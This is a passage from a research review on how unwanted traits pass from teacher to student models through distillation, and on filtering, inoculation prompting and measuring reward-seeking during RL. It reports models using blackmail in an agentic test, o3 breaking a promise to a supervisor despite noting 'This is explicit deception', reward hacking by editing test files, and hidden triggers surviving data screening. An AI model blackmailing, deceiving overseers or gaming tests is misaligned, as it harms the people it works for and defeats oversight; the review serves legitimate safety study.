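Stricter filtering made little difference. The first filter had removed 1,011 examples. When the researcher ran the autorater several times and removed every example it flagged at least once, the number rose to 1,988, but the student's average only fell to 0.63, and the results of individual training runs overlapped. Almost all of the newly flagged examples were borderline, with scores of 1 or 2. If mild examples explain the transfer, they must be even milder than these.

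Students of Gemma still scored higher than the student of Llama when the researcher divided the total emotion by the number of characters, so longer replies did not fully explain the difference.

Another possibility, based on the persona explanation, is that the student comes to identify as Gemma and acts the way its pretraining text portrays Google's models. Students can pick up a teacher's identity. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a base model called itself Claude in 2.8% of samples after training on human-written answers, 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, and 54.0% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 5. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect of this kind, so even this trait transfers from only some teachers.

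To test whether identity explained the negative emotion, the researcher removed every answer that contained a name such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" and retrained the student. The student no longer identified as Gemma, but it expressed just as much negative emotion. This rules out a persona explanation that depends on the model's name. The student could still have learned a gloomy character from the answers without linking it to a name.

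These results seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's, where the teacher made little difference to negative emotion on Olmo's prompts. The most likely reason is that the students started with different levels of negative emotion. Gemini's base model already tended to express it and continued to with every teacher, whereas Qwen's expressed it less, so it could increase more. Gemma 3 27B is also an extreme teacher, chosen because it was among the worst models on this test.

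#### Blackmail from Gemma to Nemotron

Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, resorts to blackmail nearly every time in one version of the test, where the agent's instructions to serve American interests conflict with the company's plans. After training on Gemma 4's answers to Olmo's prompts, Qwen3.5-9B-Base used blackmail in at most 1% of rollouts, but Nemotron 3 Super, an already post-trained Nvidia model with 120 billion weights, did pick up the behavior.

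| Data used to train Nemotron | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with role-play prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

The second figure combines three training runs, which ranged from 21% to 31%. The researcher classed 844 of the 20,000 prompts, or 4.2%, as role-play. Deleting these prompts had no effect, but replacing their answers with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, an assistant that uses blackmail in 2% of rollouts, removed most of the increase. This is the clearest confirmation of Google DeepMind's central result, since the teacher, student and source of replacement answers were all different. The effect was less complete than in Gemini, though, as the blackmail rate stayed well above Qwen's.

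It is unclear why the trait passed to Nemotron but not to Qwen. Blackmail in this test requires planning several steps and using an email tool, which a post-trained model might do better. But both students used the tool inconsistently, and both engaged with the scenario. In one rollout, the Qwen student dismissed the emails about the affair as "Personal—Ignore", while Nemotron considered using them as leverage even in some rollouts where it decided not to. Nemotron is also more than ten times as large as Qwen, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and earlier training.

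A third student, Llama 3.2 3B, used blackmail in at most about 3% of rollouts. It often produced gibberish in this test, so the low rate is weak evidence that it hadn't picked up the trait.

#### Denial of facts about China from Qwen to Llama

The third trait was political. Qwen3.5-9B refuses some questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs, and answers others with the claims of Chinese state media. When asked 90 such questions, it actively denied about 44% of the relevant documented facts, compared with about 1% for the base version of Llama 3.2 3B.

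The researcher trained this Llama model on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 prompts, after a classifier had removed the only four examples it found that related to sensitive Chinese topics. The student still denied about 35% of the facts.

Adding 660 new prompts about China raised or lowered this rate, depending on which model answered them. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's answers, slightly more than Qwen itself, and about 5% with answers from the more honest Gemma 3 27B. As with date confusion and blackmail, adding a small number of good answers on the relevant subject reduced the problem, while deleting data did not.

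How Qwen's other answers carry the trait remains uncertain. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content, which the classifier would not have removed, may play a part. Because the comparison was with an untrained base model, it also does not show what distillation from any teacher would do to a model this small. Training on confident answers from another teacher might also have led it to deny more facts. The test covered only China, so its results could reflect either a learned habit of denying facts about China or a habit of denying facts in general.

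### A student without its teacher's censorship

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes how the company CTGT trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The student became better at finance, but its answers on Chinese politics stayed about as open as before.

#### Matched pairs

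CTGT paired each sensitive question with a similar one about another country, because a model that avoids a question about a massacre in China may avoid questions about massacres everywhere. It matched the Tiananmen Square massacre with the Gwangju massacre in South Korea, Taiwan with Kosovo, and a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan with the seizure of bank deposits in Cyprus. Half of the 152 pairs cover core political topics, and half cover economic events with political significance.

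Four AI judges from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship, and CTGT averaged their scores. The result for a model is the average over all pairs of

gap = score on the sensitive question − score on the matched control.

A model that is equally evasive or equally open about every country has a gap near zero. A large positive gap means that the model avoids the Chinese topics in particular.

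One pair of questions concerns famines. Asked about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, DeepSeek blamed bad weather and poor agricultural management and declined to give a death toll. Asked about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and put the deaths at three to five million. The judges gave the first answer an average of 28 points out of 100 for openness and the second an average of 82. The distilled student's answer about the Great Leap Forward named collectivisation and inflated grain quotas, and received an average of 92.

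#### Results

On the 76 core political pairs, where higher scores mean more censorship, the results were:

| Model | Sensitive questions | Matched controls | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected reasoning | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

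The average gaps don't exactly match the differences between the columns because some pairs lacked a valid score. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was +32.02, while the three versions of GPT-OSS-120B had gaps between +2.58 and +3.94. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the student and the original model. They could have missed a transfer of a point or two, but not one close to the size of the teacher's gap.

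The model in the last row of the table is a useful control. CTGT made it by giving GPT-OSS hints about its own mistakes and training it on its own corrected reasoning. It did as well on financial problems as the student of DeepSeek in every training run, and scored 83.61% on the FinanceReasoning benchmark, so DeepSeek's text was not necessary for the gain in skill. Imitating DeepSeek on these problems may also have required little change in the student beyond what it could learn from itself, which would leave little opportunity for other traits to pass. This is an inference, because CTGT did not measure how far the student had moved towards DeepSeek in other respects.

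#### CTGT's interest in the result

CTGT benefits if customers believe that distillation does not pass the teacher's censorship to the student. It markets its work to financial firms, and the page that reports the study also advertises a finance model as 62 times cheaper per query than a competitor. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the research helps American companies make the case for using cheaper Chinese models or distilling from them.

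CTGT published its questions, controls, scoring instructions and code under the name LineageEval, so others can run the test on their own models. It ran DeepSeek on its own machines to avoid any moderation that a commercial provider might add. According to its launch post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT released the weights of a smaller, 20-billion-parameter finance model but offers the larger one only through an online playground, where outsiders can question it but cannot examine its weights.

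The design may also have made the outcome likely from the start. A reader of the launch post asked whether it wasn't "rather self evident", given how narrow the training data was. The result is relevant to a company that wants only financial skill from DeepSeek, which might use similar data. It is less reassuring for a developer who trains a general assistant on a Chinese model's answers to every kind of prompt, as Olmo's developers did.

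### Distilling motivated reasoning

The traits discussed so far were habits of expression, political claims and conduct in one contrived scenario. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) examines whether a way of reasoning can also be passed on. A model engages in motivated reasoning when it starts from the conclusion it favours and then justifies it, for instance by explaining why a rule does not apply to the case.

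The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to prefer gambles to guaranteed outcomes. When a rule required the guaranteed option, it sometimes chose the gamble anyway and rationalised the choice. Unlike the traits of Gemini and Gemma, this one was instilled deliberately, but through training rather than a system prompt.

Koghuashvili had this teacher and the original Qwen3.5-9B each write three sets of reasoning and answers. The first set covered dilemmas in which either option was allowed, and the second covered dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option. The third was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule. Koghuashvili then trained a separate Qwen student on each of the six sets. The three students trained on the original model's sets were the controls.

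Students of the motivated teacher learned to rationalise breaking a rule. This could happen even when they were trained on dilemmas in which either option was allowed, so no answer in the training data broke a rule. A filter that checked each answer for violations would have deleted nothing. The trait also passed to Gemma 4 12B and to an 8-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had earlier trained on R1's answers. Subliminal learning could have contributed to the Qwen students' result, because they probably shared most of their starting weights with the teacher, but it is unlikely to explain the Gemma and Llama results.

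Simple generalisation is more plausible here than with Llama and China. The training text openly includes the teacher's preference for gambles and its arguments for them, even when the gambles are permitted. A student that learns to argue for permitted gambles may also argue for gambles that a rule forbids.

The finding matters because developers often use SFT on another model's reasoning to give their own model skills that the teacher gained through RL. RL can also produce motivated reasoning as a side effect, when the reward conflicts with rules that the model later has to follow. A developer who never used such a reward could still end up with a model that learned motivated reasoning from its teacher.

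### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every part of their design. In the table, "varied" prompts come from Olmo's SFT data, and an "assistant" is a model that had already been post-trained.

| Teacher's trait | Prompts | Student | Did the trait pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's date confusion and blackmail | 10,000 varied | Gemini 3 Flash, base model | Yes |
| Gemma's negative emotion | 20,000 varied | Qwen3.5-9B, base model | Yes, but milder |
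| Gemma's blackmail | 20,000 varied | Qwen3.5-9B, base model | No |
| Gemma's blackmail | 20,000 varied | Nemotron 3 Super, assistant | Partly |
| Qwen's denial of facts about China | 20,000 varied | Llama 3.2 3B, base model | Yes |
| DeepSeek's political censorship | Financial reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B, assistant | No |
| Qwen variant's motivated reasoning | Dilemmas, in one set mixed with everyday tasks | Qwen, Gemma and Llama assistants | Yes |

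The sharpest conflict is between the two experiments on Chinese censorship. No one has tested the possible reasons separately, so the explanations below are inferences from the experiments' designs.

The breadth of the prompts is the most likely reason. DeepSeek's political habits may have no effect on how it calculates a bond's yield. Olmo's prompts cover many subjects and include requests for opinions, stories and explanations, which give a teacher's attitudes more chances to show. A teacher's answers to general political prompts could carry its sympathies even if no prompt mentions China. Phantom transfer was also stronger with open-ended prompts than with narrower ones.

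The student's earlier training probably matters as well. A base model has no settled way of answering as an assistant, so it picks one up from the answers it is trained on. GPT-OSS-120B had already learned to answer political questions openly, and nothing in the finance data contradicted that. The success of swapping fits this explanation, because swapping also gives the student specific examples of good behaviour on the relevant subject. But earlier training does not always protect a student, since Nemotron was already an assistant too and still became about five times as likely to use blackmail.

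A high learning rate could explain part of the transfer in the open replication, because it makes each example change the student more. A developer who wants to add one skill without disturbing the rest of the model would normally choose a lower rate. But the high rate was not enough to pass blackmail on to Qwen, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

Some traits may also need fewer relevant examples in the training data to be passed on. Negative emotion can show in the wording of almost any reply, while blackmail requires a particular situation and a series of actions. Censorship depends on the topic, so it should be hard to pass on through unrelated text. CTGT's result fits that expectation better than the Llama result does.

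The two experiments on China also measured different things. The Llama test counted denied facts, while the GPT-OSS test compared evasion on Chinese topics with evasion on similar topics elsewhere. If distillation had made Llama more likely to deny facts about every country, its score on the first test would rise, but the gap between Chinese and other topics on the second would stay near zero. Running CTGT's matched pairs on the Llama student would show whether this happened. To test whether the breadth of the prompts matters, someone could train GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers to Olmo's prompts, with the same learning rate and number of examples as in the finance run, and check whether the gap appears.

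## Experiments in removing inherited traits

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports experiments in removing unwanted traits from a model. Deleting the training examples thought to teach a trait and training the model again did not work, but replacing the answers to the same prompts did. However, the researchers had guessed which groups of prompts might matter, and a more careful search might have found better examples to delete.

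In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) searched more carefully by trying four kinds of training data attribution on Olmo 3.

### Tools for finding the responsible examples

The simplest tool is an autorater. Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash score every training document from −5 to 5 for each trait. They told it to ignore the topic and look for habits, such as excessive hedging, that might encourage the trait indirectly.

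A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations. A larger Olmo model wrote some answers that strongly showed the trait and others that showed the opposite, and the researchers found the direction *w* that best separated the two sets of activations. The score of a document *x* is

*w* · (*h*(*x*) − μ),

where *h*(*x*) is the model's average activation on that document and μ is the average over all documents. A high score means that the document lies unusually far in the direction of the trait.

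For activation comparison, the researchers ran the versions of the model from before and after SFT on questions that bring out the trait and averaged the difference in their activations. A document scores highly if its activations shifted in a similar direction.

Gradient-based methods estimate what would happen to the trait if an example counted slightly more in training. If ∇ℓ(*x*) is the gradient of the model's error on a training example and ∇ℓ(*q*) is the gradient on an answer that shows the trait, the classical estimate is

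influence = ∇ℓ(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*x*),

where *H* describes how the error curves as the weights change. A positive value means that more weight on *x* would make the answer *q* more likely. *H* is far too large to compute for a language model, so Rosser and Lee used an approximation called EKFAC, which took about two hours on eight high-end processors.

### Deleting examples from Olmo's training data

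Repeating Olmo's full SFT for every test would have cost too much, so Rosser and Lee used a cheaper version. They trained the 7-billion-parameter midtrained model with rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of Olmo's SFT data.

They chose seven traits that seemed to appear during SFT:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
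- leaning towards liberal political views
- leaning towards the views of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

The researchers tested each trait with 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers. For each trait and tool, they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of documents, retrained the model and tested it again. They repeated this with the top 25%, and compared the results with those from deleting the same number of documents at random.

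Targeted deletion clearly affected only refusal. For the other traits, it was generally no better than random deletion, regardless of the tool used to select documents. The probe seemed to work on ethical frameworks only because that training run went badly, leaving a model that scored like the mid-trained one on every trait.

The persistence of the phrase "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising result. Only about 0.2% of the documents contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so deleting 10% of the documents could have removed every such document. The retrained model still used the phrase as much as before.

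Rosser and Lee then trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Six of the seven traits still appeared, although bold type and the validation of feelings were less common. Refusal did not increase, but it came back when they supplemented the coding data with the documents that the autorater or probe had ranked highest for refusal. Refusal is therefore the only one of the seven traits whose source they could find with these tools.

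They also tried editing the data instead of deleting it, but removing every bold marker from the training documents did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. This result is less certain than the others, because a reader who made a quick attempt to replicate it reported that removing bold type from the right part of the data did help.

The cheaper model is a rough substitute for the published Olmo. It gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Olmo, so some of the measured traits may reflect how well the model had learned to answer questions.

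### The same tools on planted data

The failure could mean that the tools are bad at finding the right documents. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each tool then picked 6,000 examples to delete.

| How the examples were chosen | Share of the bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
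|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based estimate | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Autorater | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

The autorater and the probe removed most or all of the misalignment. The gradient-based method found more of the bad examples than activation comparison did but left twice as much misalignment, so it matters which bad examples remain as well as how many.

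The tools can therefore find the examples responsible for a trait when those examples form a distinct set, which suggests that most of Olmo's traits had no such set. But the test on planted data was much easier, because half the dataset was bad, all the bad examples were of one kind, and the researchers deleted half the data instead of a tenth or a quarter. Planting a fainter trait in a small share of the data would show how weak a signal the tools can detect.

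Deleting training data has also reduced a trait that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes a side effect of preference tuning in the older OLMo 2. The 7-billion-weight model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction before this tuning, but complied with them afterwards. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used a probe to trace the change to preference data and reduced it by filtering that data. Like the one success in the Olmo 3 study, this case concerns refusal, which may depend on a more recognisable set of examples than a general manner of answering does.

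### Two explanations for the failure of deletion

One explanation is that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset, as it seems to be in phantom transfer, so the documents left after a deletion are enough to teach the trait.

The other is a version of the persona explanation, in which SFT brings out an assistant character the model has already learned. Olmo's midtraining data include worked reasoning and instructions with answers, some from a collection its developers later reused for SFT. If Olmo learned the character from these data, almost any assistant examples could bring out the whole character, even if they are all about code.

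Rosser and Lee favour the second explanation for Olmo 3. The mid-trained model usually drifts off topic instead of answering, which lowers its score on every trait. When they started its reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, its scores moved towards those of the model after SFT. The difference disappeared for some traits but remained for bold type, refusal and the validation of feelings, the same three traits that were weaker after training on code alone.

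If the character came from midtraining, deletion should work better on a model that skipped that stage. The researchers repeated part of the study on the pretraining-only version of Olmo. This model needed four times as much training to act as an assistant, and then showed mostly the same traits. Deletion worked somewhat better than before, especially for the validation of feelings, and narrow training data reproduced the traits less fully. Both results fit the midtraining explanation, but it does not account for deletion's failure to stop the mid-trained model from validating feelings, a habit that model does seem to have learned from SFT.

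The coding experiment also doesn't show where the character comes from. The same teachers probably wrote most of the coding solutions and most of the other answers, so the student could have inferred the character from their style. Training on another teacher's solutions to the same coding problems would help to test this. Google DeepMind advises developers to use inheritance instead of fighting it, because once they have trained a good behaviour into a teacher, for example through RL, passing it on to later models is easier than filtering out a bad one.

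### Screening data before training

Developers can also use the direction of a trait to predict what a dataset will do before they train on it. For a prompt *x* with the dataset's answer *y* and the model's own answer *y*′, the projection difference is

*v* · [*h*(*x*, *y*) − *h*(*x*, *y*′)],

where *v* is the trait's direction and *h* is the activation on the prompt and answer. If the dataset's answers lie further along *v* than the answers the model would give anyway, training on them will probably strengthen the trait.

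*Concept Influence* (2026) connects this method to gradient-based attribution. Classical influence estimates usually start from one particular answer, so they may capture that answer's wording instead of the general trait. The paper replaces the answer with a direction inside the model, and shows that projection differences and simple probe scores approximate the result. These approximations run more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods.

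In *Concept Influence*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on more data improved its instruction following but also raised its score for "evil" behaviour. The paper reports that training on only the 5% of examples that a probe-like filter rated safest gave the same ability as the full dataset, with a much lower evil score. This may have worked partly because keeping only 5% of the data is a far more drastic change than deleting 10%.

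For preference tuning, the natural comparison is between the better and worse answers in each pair. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) projected the differences between these answers onto directions for various values and used them to predict how preference tuning would change the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the order was predicted perfectly. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then fell during preference tuning.

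The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes a related method from Goodfire that predicts which behaviours preference data will strengthen. Ai2 says preference tuning made Olmo more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction, and that Goodfire traced part of this change to its source.

Such predictions can add up a faint signal over a whole dataset, so they might give warning of a trait that deleting examples would not remove. But they need a direction for each trait, so someone has to think of the trait first. Filters also depend on accurate labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which concerns pretraining, notes that good labels are expensive and that some models might learn from just a few mislabelled examples. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training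 data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use inoculation prompting to permit cheating in RL, and it also works for repairing SFT data. They keep the examples but add a system prompt with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then omit that prompt when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code, though the model trained on insecure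 code still learned to write it.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising to the model. Training changes the weights to reduce the model's errors. A model instructed to speak Spanish already assigns a high probability to Spanish text, so training has less error to reduce and puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The meaning of the prompt matters, since a prompt worded much like a successful one, but without any mention of the insecure code, did not prevent misalignment.

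Critics argue that part of the effect arises because a model trained with a fixed prompt may learn to show a trait only when that prompt, or something like it, is present. A test without the prompt then misses the trait. Some unrelated prompts, such as a scientific fact, also suppress traits in this way, including ones the developer wants to keep. Using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt can restore the wanted traits, but often brings back the unwanted ones too.

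In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found such hidden traits in inoculated models. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not have this effect on the original model. In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name with the formatting instruction used in those 90 examples. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most training runs. But with that prompt present, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

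The hidden trait may be weaker when a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned after training on its own text, and 21.6% after training on text from a Qwen model. Under prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt, the version trained on its own text showed no misalignment. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production RL, where a model presumably trains on its own output. Distillation uses another model's output, so the 21.6% figure is probably the better guide to inherited traits.

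### Repairs for subliminal learning

Inoculation requires the developer to name the trait, which is difficult if the data show no sign of it. Tan and colleagues report only "signs of life" for inoculation against subliminal learning. Yanagisawa and colleagues developed a method that does not depend on knowing the trait. Their "liminal training" adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = error on the teacher's text + λ(*t*) × distance from the original model.

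The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from those of its starting model. In the main experiments, the weight λ stayed at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero.

Averaged over five models, the penalty had these effects, in percentage points:

| Change from the original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
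|---|---|---|
| Naming the teacher's animal, after training on numbers | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Naming the teacher's animal, after training on maths | +3.3 | +0.85 |
| Score on school maths | +23.0 | +22.2 |

The results varied between models. In Gemma 3 4B, the preference still rose by 4.1 points after training on maths with the penalty, compared with 13.3 points without it. Llama 3 8B lost about seven points of its gain in maths. The method also worked on a visible trait. Students trained on French reasoning still answered in English when asked in English, and they kept much of their improvement in maths.

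A penalty applied only in the first pass worked about as well as the full schedule, while a late penalty removed less of the trait and did more harm to maths performance. This fits the finding that traits often appear early in training. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the data, but the trait remained in many cases. Freezing some of the student's layers reduced the trait only partly, and freezing more layers further reduced the student's ability.

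Liminal training suits a developer who wants to add one skill to a finished assistant. It would probably be less useful for turning a base model into an assistant, because the student model then has to change much more. The team tested the method only on harmless traits and small models.

### Adding clean data

Developers might also try to dilute a bad influence by mixing good examples into the training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing these examples by comparing how well an aligned model and a misaligned model predict them. The best examples are those that the misaligned model predicts much worse than the aligned model does, because a student that became misaligned would also predict them poorly.

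However, diluting bad training data can hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, with a rate of 0.41% under the same prompt.

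Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can create a trait that the bad data alone did not teach. They instructed Qwen3-8B to speak only German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

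Longer training does not explain this, because training on the German speaker's lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Training on twenty times as many of those lists produced German in at most 4% of answers. Removing the names from the data eliminated the effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression. In the original 5,000 examples, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the student cannot tell which of the two goes with German. It links German mainly to the task, which is the larger and easier feature, and the link does not show in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The predicted strength of the trait when the name appears is

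*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how much evidence it takes to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the values that the team chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76.

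The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data will not help. As predicted, the German disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. But the formula cannot explain why a large enough set of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean data, as it did in Gemma 3 4B.

The same thing happened with inoculation prompting. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking under a prompt that permitted it. When the training data contained only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, not far above the original model's 4.3%. When the examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest was the model's own normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the permissive prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%.

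These experiments used small models and purpose-built data, but the conditions resemble the distillation of several specialist models into one student. If the coding specialist has an unwanted trait and the others do not, their answers could act as the clean data and code as the trigger. The student would show the trait only when it works on code, and an auditor who tested the specialist's data alone might find nothing wrong. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before mixing the data, developers remove templates and tags that reveal which model wrote an answer, but they have not tested this.

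## Experiments with reinforcement learning

RL gives developers less material to search for signs of an unwanted trait than distillation, where they can check the teacher's answers. In RL, the model writes its own answers during training, and the reward is often just a pass or a fail. Experiments on how RL for capability changes other traits have had mixed results. In one RL run, OpenAI's o3 increasingly did what it believed its grader would reward, even against the wishes of its users and developer. A similar test found no such change in Olmo 3, and two Gemini models behaved much the same on safety tests with and without RL.

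### Contrasting beliefs about the grader

During RL, a program or model called the grader scores answers. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that tries to please the grader gives the same answers as one that tries to do what the developer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour follows. The paper considers a model more reward-seeking the more its behaviour follows the changed belief.

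Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because models may recognise that they are being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. The team therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a claim as fact. They used a separate set of about 4,600 documents for each party's supposed preference. The documents described what the party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

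The researchers started with harmless points of coding style, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of answers that use comprehensions, then

gap = *R*(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

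If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader rather than users. A negative gap means it follows users. To combine results from different tests, the team used differences in log-odds, log(*R* / (1 − *R*)), so that they could still detect changes in habits already close to 0% or 100%.

The method needs two parties with opposite wishes because a model may assume that everyone agrees. In an early version, the documents covered only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions. The documents had changed its behaviour, but it still aimed to please the leadership.

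### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from one RL run of o3, a reasoning model. The run trained the model for capability and included no safety training. The experiment used three style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of parties in both directions.

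Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and the EU regulation, changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have changed too if later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems but uneven on some of the other tests, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

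The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
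|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In one rollout from the late checkpoint, the model wrote "This is explicit deception" in its reasoning and broke the promise anyway. The researchers picked that example by hand, but each rate comes from about 300 rollouts. A second test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

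The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. They could, however, make it honest by convincing it that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who saw this model keep its promises in a test could not tell whether it would also keep them when it expected a different grader, or none.

#### Checks on the measurement

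To test whether the method can identify whom a model was trained to please, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified all three correctly. On the other three tests, it still identified two of the versions correctly, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team's explanation is that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that this version had learned its new loyalty less thoroughly.

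Redwood Research also supplied two models it had trained with RL on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the test files. In the version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat this way, the average gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. This matches Redwood's separate impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and did so more openly.

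The evidence for a trend over training still comes from one RL run of one model, mostly on short tasks. It also doesn't show why the model follows the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that the results fit both a schemer and a model that wants reward for its own sake. To tell these apart, the post suggests changing a different belief, about whether graders have any power over the model's ability to reach its long-term goal, because only a schemer should respond to that change.

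### The failed replication in Olmo 3

vigji found no growth in reward-seeking when repeating the experiment on published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RL.

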